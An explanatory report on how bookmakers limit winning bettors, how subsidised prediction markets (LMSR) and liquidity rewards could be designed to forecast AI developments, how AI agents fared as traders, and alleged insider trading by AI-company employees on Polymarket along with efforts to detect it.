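The Massachusetts Gaming Commission tested directly whether bookmakers limit customers for skill by asking every licensed bookmaker in the state for customers' stake factors and closing line values. It reported that customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have a lowered limit, and those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. Bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts as of December 2024, and about 70% of those accounts could bet less than a quarter of the normal maximum. The comparable British figure, for stake factors alone, is 2.68%, but it excludes dormant accounts, which the Massachusetts figure may include.

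When the regulators asked again six months later, most stake factors were the same, even for customers whose closing line value had changed substantially. A customer who was limited by mistake, or who has since lost his edge, can therefore expect to stay limited.

In February 2026, the commission approved a rule that makes bookmakers notify customers they limit and tell them why and in which markets. Bookmakers have 48 hours to do so, according to *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026). The rule took effect on June 1 and also covers customers they had limited earlier. It doesn't restrict the limits themselves.

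The first notices were vague. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* quotes one from DraftKings that cited activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", which could describe any good bet. Fanatics told customers that their behaviour matched that of a network of restricted users. Some bettors reported that bookmakers had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*, and a spokesperson for the regulator said the rule had not been written with closures in mind. Bookmakers have a reason to be vague, since skilled customers could learn from a precise explanation what to hide.

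### Why bookmakers prefer limits to better odds

The economist Steven Levitt (2004), in *Why Are Gambling Markets Organised So Differently from Financial Markets?*, used data on American football bets to show that bookmakers take large positions on the outcome. They forecast games better than their customers do and set odds that exploit the customers' biases, such as a fondness for favourites. If they instead adjusted the odds until both sides had attracted equal money, as is popularly believed, they would collect their margin whoever won and have little reason to fear skilled customers.

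Suppose customers stake $110 to win $100 on whether the favourite will win by more than a set number of points. If each side of the bet has an even chance of winning, the bookmaker makes an average of $5 per bet. Suppose also that two thirds of customers back the favourite whatever the number of points. The bookmaker can then raise the number until the favourite has only a 47% chance of covering it. On average, he makes $11.30 on each bet on the favourite and loses $1.30 on each bet on the underdog, which comes to $7.10 per bet overall. But a customer who notices can bet on underdogs all season and make money. By limiting how much that customer can bet, the bookmaker keeps the extra profit from everyone else.

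Pinnacle is the best-known of the bookmakers that accept winning customers. It works on low margins and takes winners' bets up to a posted limit. When a skilled customer bets the maximum, Pinnacle changes the odds but not the customer's limit. Suppose such a bookmaker sells a $1 payout for 50 cents when the right price is 55 cents, accepts $500 at a time, and raises the price by a cent after each bet from a known winner. Five bets correct the price and cost the bookmaker about $150 on average. Later customers get an accurate price with a small margin, and the bookmaker needs enough of their bets to recover that loss.

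With a limit of $5,000, the same correction would have cost about $1,500. A bookmaker therefore saves money by starting with low limits and raising them as the event nears, when the odds already reflect most of what skilled bettors know. Bookmakers that restrict winners also vary their limits over time. FanDuel told the Massachusetts Gaming Commission that every customer's maximum bet depends on the event, the market and the time of the bet.

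Customers on a betting exchange bet against each other. The exchange loses fees if winners drive the losers away, but it can charge the winners extra instead of limiting their bets. Betfair, the largest exchange, began charging its most consistent winners extra in 2008, and in 2011 it raised the top rate to 60% of profits. A customer who faces that rate and spends $20,000 on research has to win $50,000 to get the money back. Such customers can still bet as much as others will accept, but the charge makes expensive research harder to justify.

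Australian racing authorities have restricted the bookmakers instead. New South Wales introduced minimum-bet rules in 2014, and other states followed. In New South Wales, larger bookmakers must accept any customer's bet on a city thoroughbred race if the potential winnings are no more than A$2,000, which at odds of 5.00 means a stake of A$500. The rules apply only on the day of the race, so bookmakers can still limit bets at their early odds. When a Massachusetts commissioner asked about the Australian approach, the consultant replied that bookmakers would react and might make the product worse for casual bettors, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). He offered no Australian data, but bookmakers who have to accept skilled bets can recover the cost by offering everyone worse odds or posting odds later.

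### Other people's accounts and disguised bets

A limited customer can bet through a friend whose account still has the normal maximum. If the bookmaker needs 16 bets to detect a 5% edge, a customer with that edge who bets $1,000 each time makes $800 on average before the friend's account is limited too. He can give the friend a share of the profit and repeat the process with another friend. Rhodes worries that restrictions encourage this practice, known as multi-accounting, because the practice undermines the identity checks that bookmakers use against crime.

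A skilled customer can also disguise himself as a casual bettor by adding random bets. Suppose he expects to gain $50 on each skilled bet of $1,000, and with each one he places a random $200 bet, on which he expects to lose 5%, or $10, to the bookmaker's margin. If the bookmaker takes a simple average of closing line value across his bets, the two cancel out and he appears to have no skill. If the bookmaker weights each bet by its stake, his edge is still 3.3%. Bookmakers also look for groups of accounts that make the same bets at the same time, which is presumably how Fanatics found its network, though friends who share tips would look much the same.

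### Whether the limits are fair

Bookmakers defend limits as a way to control risk. FanDuel argues that limits deter cheats and let it offer new sports and leagues before it knows how to price them. Caesars says some of the customers it limits may have inside information. A ban on limits could also hurt casual bettors. The commenter who wrote as an insider predicted that his sportsbook would respond to strict notice rules by offering suspected winners worse odds or delaying their bets.

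British law largely allows bookmakers to restrict winning customers. Nobody has a right to place a bet, and Rhodes notes that discrimination law doesn't protect successful bettors. The law firm Wiggin argues in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* that bookmakers who have warned customers about restrictions aren't being unfair if they later impose one without giving reasons.

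Customers object that bookmakers advertise a contest anyone can win and then remove the winners. Kaunitz and colleagues compare this to bait advertising, in which a shop promotes goods it doesn't intend to sell. One bettor told the Massachusetts commission that he has millions of dollars but can't bet $50 on a game, while bookmakers constantly send offers to his college-aged son, who has $200 and bets on long shots. The commission's data fit his complaint, since customers with raised limits were far more likely to have VIP status.

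The need to control risk justifies a moderate limit better than a tiny one. If a customer has a 5% edge, a $50 bet costs the bookmaker $2.50 on average, so cutting the maximum to $1.25 saves very little on each bet. The main effect of such a low limit is to make the customer leave. A bookmaker who wants that could close the account, and the customer would at least know he was unwanted before depositing more money.

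### What an AI evaluation market can borrow

Someone who runs a market to learn about AI can keep the same records as a bookmaker, but use them to raise successful traders' limits instead of lowering them. She might let every trader stake $50 on a question, then raise the limit to $500 for those who repeatedly buy before the price moves their way. Since a small minority of traders makes most of the price corrections, finding these people early would be valuable. She would lose more money to them but would also learn more.

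Closing line value is less reliable in a small market, because a trader's own purchases can set the closing price. Suppose he pushes a contract on a model launch from 50 to 60 cents and nobody trades after him. He has beaten the closing price even if he knew nothing about the launch. The organiser should count only price movements that other traders caused, or wait for results. Results accumulate slowly, because an AI forecaster may find only a dozen questions a year worth betting on, while a football bettor can place hundreds of bets in a season.

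Betting limits that rise over time work well for a score on an outside test that nobody has run yet, because traders can correct the early price cheaply. They work badly for a launch date, because the limit would be highest in the final days, when the lab's staff are most likely to know the date.

Applying stake factors to winners would do the most damage. Suppose an outsider can spend $20,000 on tests that would raise his estimate of a model's chance of passing a safety evaluation from 50% to 80%. If contracts cost 50 cents, he expects to make 30 cents on each, so he must buy about 67,000 of them, for $33,000, to recover the cost of the tests. A $1,000 limit caps his expected gain at $600, and a stake factor of 0.01 reduces it to $6, so he won't run the tests. An employee who already knows the answer has no costs to recover and may still bet, if the lab's rules allow it. Low limits would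 therefore drive away people who have to pay for their information sooner than they would drive away insiders.

Even the prospect of a limit could put the outsider off, because he has to pay for the tests before he can bet. Britain's Gambling Commission addresses a similar problem in *Free bets and account restrictions in relation to sports betting*, under which a restriction must not take away a promotion's free bets from customers who have already placed the qualifying bets. An evaluation market could likewise promise to apply new limits only to questions it hasn't yet opened. To let the outsider win back $20,000 spent on testing, it can cap its total loss on the question instead of each winner's bets.

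## Subsidised markets that pay for information with a capped loss

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) lets a sponsor set the most she can lose on a question, however many insiders trade. It is an automated market maker that uses a formula to price every trade, and the sponsor covers any loss. Hanson proposed market scoring rules, the family that includes LMSR, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* as a remedy for thin markets, where someone with information may find nobody to trade with.

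On a yes-or-no question, the formula keeps track of how many yes contracts (*y*) and no contracts (*n*) traders hold:

*C* = *b* ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*))

A trader who buys contracts pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The sponsor picks the constant *b*, in dollars, and a larger *b* makes the price harder to move. The price of the next small fraction of a yes contract is:

price = exp(*y*/*b*) / (exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*))

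Suppose *b* is $1,000 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50 cents. Buying 100 yes contracts would raise it to 52.5 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 90% chance buys until the price reaches 90 cents, which takes 2,197 contracts in total. His purchase raises *C* from $693.15 to $2,302.59, so he pays the difference, $1,609.44, or about 73 cents a contract. If the event happens, he collects $2,197 and makes $588. If it doesn't, he loses the $1,609.

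His profit depends only on the old and new prices:

profit if the event happens = *b* ln(new price / old price)

If the event doesn't happen, the same formula applies to the prices of the no contract, which here fell from 50 cents to 10.

If a second trader then moves the price from 90 to 95 cents and the event happens, he makes $54. Together the two make $642, the same as one trader would have made by moving the price from 50 to 95 cents. For a given outcome, the sponsor's loss therefore depends only on the first and last prices, so a group of forecasters costs no more than a single one, as Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. Since the price can't go above $1, the sponsor's maximum loss is *b* ln(1/0.5), or $693. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) also derives the general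 maximum, which is *b* ln *N* for a question with *N* possible answers and equal starting prices. A market on which of ten labs will release a model first could cost her up to $2,303.

With *b* at $498, the rule behaves much like the market maker who assumed that 10% of her customers were informed. Each purchase of 100 contracts multiplies the odds by 1.22, as it did in her market, and the maximum loss is $345, close to her $321.

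### Starting from a confident price

A sponsor who already has a good forecast can open the market at that forecast instead of at 50 cents. The table shows what she loses, with *b* at $1,000, if traders push the price all the way to the right answer.

| Starting price | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Average loss if the starting price is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $693 | $693 | $693 |
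| 80 cents | $223 | $1,609 | $500 |
| 90 cents | $105 | $2,303 | $325 |
| 99 cents | $10 | $4,605 | $56 |

Opening at a confident price costs her less on average, because traders have less to tell her, but it raises her worst-case loss. To open at 99 cents and still risk only $693, she would have to cut *b* to about $150, and small trades would then move the price much further. The large payments in the third column may still be worth making, because if she opens at 99 cents on "the model will pass its safety test", the $4,605 goes to the person who knew it would fail.

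Opening at 50 cents out of caution can waste money. If public information already puts the chance at 90%, the first trader can expect to make $368 from the sponsor by moving the price to 90 cents. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, raises a similar concern about how people judge these markets. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, praised a study of about one million contracts and questions in which events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. Decker replies that a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance would pass that test without providing any information. An LMSR sponsor can see how much traders improved on her starting price, because she pays them according to that improvement, but the figure means little if she could have found a better starting price for free.

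### How much information the budget buys

The outsider can spend $20,000 on tests that would move his estimate from 50% to 80% if they go well, or to 20% if they go badly. He expects to make 0.193 × *b* by moving the price to his new estimate. To recover the $20,000, he needs *b* to be about $104,000, which caps the sponsor's loss at about $72,000. In the rough calculation from Kyle's model, it took $8 million of noise trading to repay research of the same cost. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that someone has to lose money to people who pay for their information, and here the sponsor agrees to take that loss. The outsider still needs a lot of capital, because he has to stake $95,000 and will lose it one time in five.

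On average, only $20,000 of the $72,000 goes to him. The other $52,000 goes to whoever moves the price from his estimate to the final answer. If the market is still open when the lab publishes the test result at noon, that person may just be the first to read it, in which case the sponsor would have spent most of her budget on a result she was about to get for free.

She can avoid this by closing the market before the announcement, if she knows when it is coming. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) describes a less abrupt method, in which the market maker reduces liquidity when information comes out, suddenly or gradually, without raising the maximum loss. Both methods also reduce the reward for a late leak, so a sponsor who hopes to hear from employees in the last week has to decide how much a warning that late is worth.

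The logarithmic formula is one of several with a capped loss. Chen and Pennock (2007) compared them in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* and proved that, for a given maximum loss, no formula is more liquid than the others at every price. Some absorb larger trades near 50 cents, and others near $0 or $1, where questions about rare accidents are likely to trade. The logarithmic formula has an advantage for conditional questions, because Hanson showed that it is the only one under which bets on whether a model will cause an accident if released don't change the market's probability of a release.

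### Traders who can come back

Under the LMSR, a trader maximises his expected profit by moving the price to the probability he believes. With *b* at $1,000 and a starting price of 50 cents, someone who believes 80% expects to make $193 if he moves the price to 80 cents, $167 if he stops at 70 and $148 if he goes on to 90. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with AI traders in an LMSR market, states that a trader will move the price all the way to his belief if he is indifferent to risk and cares only about his profit from the current round. If he is cautious or short of money, he stops early but still moves the price towards his belief.

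Someone who can trade again later may profit more by hiding what they know or misleading others. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) calls these reticence and deception. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* studies the simplest case, a 2020 model with three rounds in which one trader moves first and last and another moves in between. Whether honesty is more profitable depends on how the two traders' information combines.

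Suppose Ann and Bob each test a model once to see whether it is safe, and each test is right 80% of the time. Their information overlaps, so after the first trade the price already reflects much of what the second test found. The first to trade expects to earn $193 and the second $126, which gives both a reason to hurry.

Now suppose the model will pass an evaluation only if two filters both work. Ann knows whether the first works and Bob knows whether the second does. Each filter has an even chance of working, so the market opens at 25 cents. Here the first to trade expects to make $216 and the second $347, because each piece of information is worth more once the other is in the price. Each would rather trade second, so the price may not reflect what they know until just before the market closes.

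Ann can also bluff when she knows that her filter has failed and the model can't pass. She could buy yes contracts until the price reaches 50 cents, as if her filter worked, which costs her $405. If Bob's filter works and he trusts her, he might push the price to 95 cents, and Ann could then make nearly $3,000 by driving it down to zero. If his filter has failed too, he drives it to zero himself and she makes nothing more. On average the bluff earns her about $1,090, compared with $288 for honest trading in the first round. Bob pays for this, since the sponsor loses $288 either way. But once Bob suspects a bluff, he will also give less weight to Ann's honest trades.

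Yiling Chen and colleagues proved the general result, which *The Structure of Signals* (2012) recounts. If the traders' signals are independent readings of the same outcome, like the two tests, honest trading is an equilibrium, meaning that neither trader gains by deviating while the other is honest. If one signal gives no information about the other, like the two filters, honest trading is not an equilibrium and bluffing can be profitable.

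Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami analysed the same problem in 2008 and proposed shrinking the payoffs of later trades so that traders earn less by waiting. In the filter example, a 40% cut would reduce the second trader's payoff to $208, and both traders would then prefer to go first. The same cut would also penalise an honest outsider whose tests take a month. A sponsor needs the cut less if it expects only insiders who each hold their information alone. For example, an employee who alone knows the launch date can't save money by splitting up his order, as Kyle's insider does, because the total cost under an LMSR depends only on the starting and ending prices.

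### Paying for liquidity on an exchange

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead of an LMSR. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that LMSR markets were more accurate than order books in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. But the exchanges already have traders, so a sponsor may prefer to pay for a better market there.

She can do so with liquidity rewards, which are payments to market makers who keep buy and sell orders posted close to the current price. Unlike the sponsor of an LMSR, she pays people for being available to trade rather than for correcting the price, so she pays even if nobody learns anything. Her cost is fixed. At $30 a day, a market costs about $5,500 for six months. The market makers bear the risk of trading with insiders, and a single $500 loss would wipe out about 17 days of rewards. They can cancel their orders when they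 suspect that news is near, so there may be the fewest orders to trade against when an employee has the most to reveal.

An early proposal by a Polymarket trader sought $55,000 to pay these rewards on ten AI markets for six months. At the time, a market on whether AI would win a mathematics olympiad gold medal drew only $5 a day. The trader, who stood to gain from the scheme, was sure it would increase trading but less sure it would improve the forecasts.

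*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an online essay, asks AI labs, large technology companies and donors to pay for much bigger markets, with contracts on AI benchmark scores and on employment and wages in individual occupations one, two and five years ahead. The employment contracts would be settled using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, which cover about 830 occupations but don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. The essay argues that such markets don't exist because few firms want to insure themselves against AI's effects on jobs, and because traders forgo interest on money they tie up for years. It prefers liquidity rewards to having the sponsor stake capital on both sides of each question, which would leave the sponsor holding risky positions.

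The essay leaves open how much money this would take. An LMSR with one yes-or-no question per occupation at each of the three dates would have 2,490 questions, and with *b* at $1,000 the sponsor could lose up to $1.7 million. Even then, a trader could expect to recover at most $693 in research costs on any one question, which is perhaps a day of an economist's time. A forecasting tournament is cheaper. The labour automation tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which one of the platform's employees mentioned in a comment on the essay, has $35,000 in prizes. Forecasters there don't have to stake money, but they can't earn more by backing a confident forecast with a larger sum.

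### Who makes Polymarket accurate

A sponsor doesn't need a large crowd if a few skilled traders supply most of the information, as Gomez-Cram and his colleagues found on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes how they identified skilled traders among the 1.72 million accounts that traded there from 2023 to 2025. For each account, they kept the market, size, price and time of every trade, but chose at random for each event whether the account had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times and classed an account as skilled if its real profit beat more than 95% of the simulated ones.

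| Class | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

The 3.14% is weak evidence of skill by itself, since up to 5% of accounts could pass such a test by luck. Better evidence comes from classifying accounts on one set of events and testing them again on another. In that retest, 44% of the skilled accounts passed again, compared with about 10% of skilled managers in studies of mutual funds. The skilled accounts' trades also predicted the next price change and the final outcome. Yet skilled accounts and market makers together took only a little over 30% of the winnings, and lucky accounts took nearly all the rest.

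Gomez-Cram presents this as a challenge to the "wisdom of crowds", but whether it is one depends on what the phrase means. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, point out that a market price was never a simple average of opinions, so a finding that most traders add little doesn't contradict the evidence that averaging works. Researchers at the Iowa Electronic Market suggested in 1992 that a few active, unbiased traders set its prices. Crane and Strumpf found the same pattern in data that Kalshi gave them on the 2024 US election. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, but those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. The side these frequent traders took was unrelated to the politics of their home areas.

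The skilled minority also includes about 54,000 accounts, whose holders may well know different things. It still depends on everyone else's losses, and CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* suggests that other users are still losing money.

Nechepurenko objects to what the test counts as skill, because it can't distinguish a sports fan who reads injury news quickly from an official with secrets. It also can't recognise someone who bets only once. It classified three accounts as lucky, though they had bet on the removal of Venezuela's president shortly before US forces seized him. A separate screen for new accounts that made one large, profitable bet and then became inactive flagged 1,950 possible insiders in the version Nechepurenko read, about twice the number that Macey and Enriques report. About 90% of the trading was in sports, politics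 and cryptocurrency, so the results may not apply to AI, where there are fewer questions to practise on.

Crane and Strumpf's figures give a better idea of how small or restricted markets perform. They use the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and lower is better. In the presidential race, markets without betting caps scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and poll-based models scored 0.241 or worse. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Because this is only one race, the gap mostly reflects how high a probability each forecast gave Donald Trump, but it fits the view that low limits keep skilled traders from correcting the price. In 24 House of Representatives contests, where Kalshi's markets opened six days before the vote and drew less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model scored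 0.192 and the market scored 0.241. An unsubsidised market on an obscure AI question is likely to resemble those House markets more than the presidential ones.

### AI agents as traders

AI agents could supply some of the missing skill, because they can watch thousands of small markets that no professional would bother with. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time by giving each $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their stake. Their losses averaged about $5 per trade across 2,916 trades.

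The same models did better on Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole exchange instead of a fixed list. Between February 9 and March 9, they lost an average of 1.1% there and 22.6% on Kalshi. One of the six made no Polymarket trades and another made 18, so part of the improvement may come from betting less. Models whose first bet on a question was more often right ended up with more money, but those that did more research did no better. Trading costs also explain some of the loss, because the researchers valued each position at its immediate sale price, and buying and selling prices often differed by 2 to 5 cents.

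Agents like these are noise traders, which makes them useful to a sponsor. With *b* at $1,000, an agent that pushes an LMSR price from 50 to 80 cents on an event that doesn't happen loses $916, and that money goes to whoever corrects the price. The sponsor's maximum loss stays at $693.

The six models are old, and a newer one that traded profitably would make information cheaper. If an agent could do the outsider's $20,000 of research for $200, the sponsor could cut her maximum loss from $72,000 to about $720 and still make the research worth doing. Cheaper research would help most with questions that can be answered by reading public sources or testing a released model, and would help little with predicting a launch date that only the lab's staff know.

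## Insider trading by AI company employees and the rules against it

Some employees of AI companies appear to be betting on what they learn at work. The evidence so far consists of well-timed trades by unknown people, one dismissal and one prosecution. No court has yet convicted anyone in these cases.

### Bets on OpenAI and Google

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which wallet, or account, a bet came from, but not who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI in 60 wallets since March 2023, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI ousted its chief executive, Sam Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used to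 bet again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history were used to bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

The Information found a similar pattern in December 2025. A few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Nobody has publicly identified their owners, who may have been employees, friends of employees or people who guessed well.

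OpenAI has confirmed one breach of its rules. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff in early 2026 that the company had dismissed someone who had used confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI hasn't named the person or described the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether that person placed any of the flagged bets.

The Google case has gone further, with federal prosecutors in New York unsealing charges on May 27, 2026 against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. Google publishes a list called Year in Search each December, and Polymarket offered contracts on who would top it in 2025. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked up the unpublished rankings in an internal tool and bet on them under the name AlphaRaccoon. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*,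 he risked about $2.75 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that one alleged bet was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person, when most traders gave this almost no chance.

Prosecutors also allege that he tried to hide the winnings. The account sent about $5 million in cryptocurrency to another wallet. Some of that money then went to a service that claims to protect privacy by removing wallet addresses from the blockchain. After people online guessed that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google, the username disappeared from the account.

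Spagnuolo faces up to 10 years in prison for commodities fraud and up to 20 each for wire fraud and money laundering. He entered no plea at his first hearing, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), and a judge released him on a $2.25 million bond. In the latest step publicly reported, his lawyers asked the court on September 2 to dismiss the charges. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, that US law doesn't cover a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the rankings had no commercial value to Google. They don't flatly deny that he used Google's information, according to the Wired report in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

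### What makes an informed bet illegal

US commodities law bans any "manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with a swap, a future or a commodity sale (DLA Piper, 2026). Swaps are a type of derivative, legally defined to include some contracts that pay out when an event happens. CFTC Rule 180.1 applies the ban. The law doesn't ban trading on better information, but prosecutors use the rule against people who trade on important confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner.

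Under this theory, a lab engineer who bets on a launch date she learned at work breaks the rule because she owes her employer confidentiality. An analyst can bet on the same date without breaking the rule if he worked it out from job advertisements and public code.

The theory works only if the bet is a swap. The definition of a swap cited in the CFTC's 2026 proposal requires the event to be associated with "a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Spagnuolo's lawyers say that reading this to include a search ranking would turn a charity raffle or a local ping-pong match into a financial instrument. A contract on a major AI launch would fit the definition more easily, because a launch can change a company's revenue.

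An earlier case may test the point first. In April 2026, prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, with using classified plans for the capture of Venezuela's president to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reported on December 7 that he was due to stand trial in New York, where it remains open whether the contracts are swaps.

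If they are not, the commodities charge against Spagnuolo would probably fail too, but the wire fraud charge could survive. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, not a particular kind of contract. Prosecutors therefore alleged that the rankings were valuable to Google because a coordinated release attracts readers, press coverage and advertisers.

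### Looking for insiders in the trading record

Screens for insider trading mostly look for the same few signs. Unusual Whales considers the account's age, its history and the size of the bet. Nechepurenko proposes also checking where a wallet's money came from, since several new wallets funded from one source may belong to one person. For example, thirteen wallets that bet on a browser launch could belong to 13 employees or to one employee posing as several people.

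The legal scholars Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir combined five measures into a screen for suspicious trades: the bet's size relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the trader's usual bets, its profit, its timing, and how far the trader kept to one side. By Nechepurenko's account, they applied the screen to more than 210,000 wallet-market pairs and estimated $143 million in suspicious profit. The flagged trades won 69.9% of the time, but the screen selects trades partly by profit, which weakens that figure as evidence of insider trading. An exchange also can't use profit to stop a trade before the market settles.

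Clustered timing has a similar weakness. If 13 new wallets bet on the right launch date and another 13 bet on wrong ones, the winners would look suspicious only to someone who ignored the losers. The published summary of the browser bets doesn't include the number of new wallets that lost.

### An information-leakage score

Another approach is to measure how far the price moved before the news came out. Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score divides that movement by the total movement from the opening price to the final value:

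score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the announcement and pays $1, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, because half of the movement came before the news. A score of zero means the price had not moved on balance before the news, and a negative score means it had moved away from the final payout.

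The score is meaningful only if the contract opens between 10 and 90 cents, because small price movements distort the score near the extremes. If the D4vd contract opened near zero, it would fail this test. The score must also stay about the same when the analyst slightly shifts the assumed time of the news.

Most documented insider cases involve contracts with a deadline, such as "OpenAI will release a new model by December 13", and these contracts cause another problem. Suppose one opens at 60 cents with 30 days to go, and the chance of a release is the same each day until it happens. After 15 days without a release, the fair price is 37 cents. If the release then happens, the score is −0.58, although nobody traded on false information. Insiders who had pushed the price back up to 60 cents would have raised the score only to zero. Nechepurenko's correction compares the price with the 37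 cents expected by then, which gives these insiders a score of 0.58.

The score did poorly when *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tested it on 12,708 Polymarket markets in areas where insider trading seemed plausible. The score could be calculated for only 88 of them, and it stayed stable for only 12 of those when the time of the news was shifted. An AI model with web search supplied the event dates. A second, independent search of 50 markets found exactly the same date only 57.8% of the time, against a target of at least 90%. The two searches agreed 78.9% of the time on military and corporate events but only 35.7% of the time on formal regulatory decisions, which often happen in stages.

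Nechepurenko also had a list of 32 markets from eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading. The score gave a usable result for one, on US approval of Bitcoin funds, where it was 0.012, which indicates almost no leakage. Fourteen others were excluded because their wording, such as a military "strike", was too vague to date the event. An Iran contract scored 0.113 when the event was dated from news articles and −0.331 when it was dated from the settlement.

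A product launch is easier to date precisely than a military strike, so the score may work better for AI contracts. But even an accurate score measures only how early the price moved, which could be due to employees trading, a newspaper leak or a clever analyst.

### Why a skilled outsider looks like an insider

Suppose 2,000 accounts bet on a model launch and 20 of them belong to insiders. A screen that catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else would flag 16 insiders and 59 others. Nearly four in five flagged accounts would be innocent.

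Some traders without inside information will have good reasons to trade in ways that look suspicious. An analyst who finds an unannounced model's name in public code will bet heavily on one side shortly before the launch, because that is when the clue appears. She may use a new wallet so that other traders don't copy her. Someone who copies an insider's trades will buy within minutes of him without knowing anything about the lab.

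A long record of success doesn't show whether a trader is an insider, because Gomez-Cram's skill test can't distinguish public research from secret information. His team's separate screen for new accounts flagged the three wallets that had bet on the Venezuelan operation, and Nechepurenko points out that the leading wallet's profit matched the figure in the Van Dyke indictment to the dollar. This is encouraging, but it is one famous case, and nobody has published what share of the other flagged accounts belonged to insiders.

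Records of what a trader read at work are much better evidence. The case against Spagnuolo relies on the allegation that he opened the confidential data before he placed the bets, and only his employer had the records of what he opened. An exchange can give a company a list of suspicious trades, and the company can check who had opened the launch plan beforehand.

### Exclusion by employers and exchanges

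OpenAI prohibits staff from using its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. The Information reports that more companies have been extending their stock-trading policies to cover these markets. Debevoise advises companies to define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches, platform rankings and security incidents, and to log who opens sensitive data before a release.

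The exchanges used to be more welcoming to traders with inside information. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told an interviewer that people "having an edge to the market is a good thing", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In February 2026, Kalshi banned two people it accused of insider trading, one of them a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. In March, Kalshi and Polymarket US tightened their rules, which Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) links to pressure from regulators and expected legislation. The new rules bar politicians from betting on their own campaigns, athletes on their own leagues and employees on contracts tied to their employers, according to Fortune (2026). Polymarket US is a different company from the offshore operator of the platform where Spagnuolo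 allegedly traded.

On June 9, 2026, Kalshi began asking traders to name their employers in markets it rates as high-risk, Quartz (2026) reported. These are mostly markets on corporate performance, national security and major geopolitical events, according to the Miami Herald. Kalshi can block someone from a contract based on the answer, but it checks the answer only if an investigation calls for it, according to Puresource News. An employee who lies can therefore still trade, although the lie might count against him later. Asking for employers also doesn't stop an employee from tipping off a friend.

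Kalshi reported more than 150 investigations, over 100 blocked attempts at insider trading and 20 referrals to law enforcement in the first quarter of 2026, according to Roy's *Kalshi rolls out mandatory employer disclosures to curb insider trading*. The figures show that Kalshi acts on suspicions, but not how many insiders it missed.

### The CFTC's proposed rule

The CFTC could also keep some contracts off the exchanges. Under a rule it proposed on June 10, 2026, reasons to prohibit a contract would include a "particular risk" of insiders exploiting confidential information, unclear settlement terms and a risk of manipulation. The usefulness of the information would count in the contract's favour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

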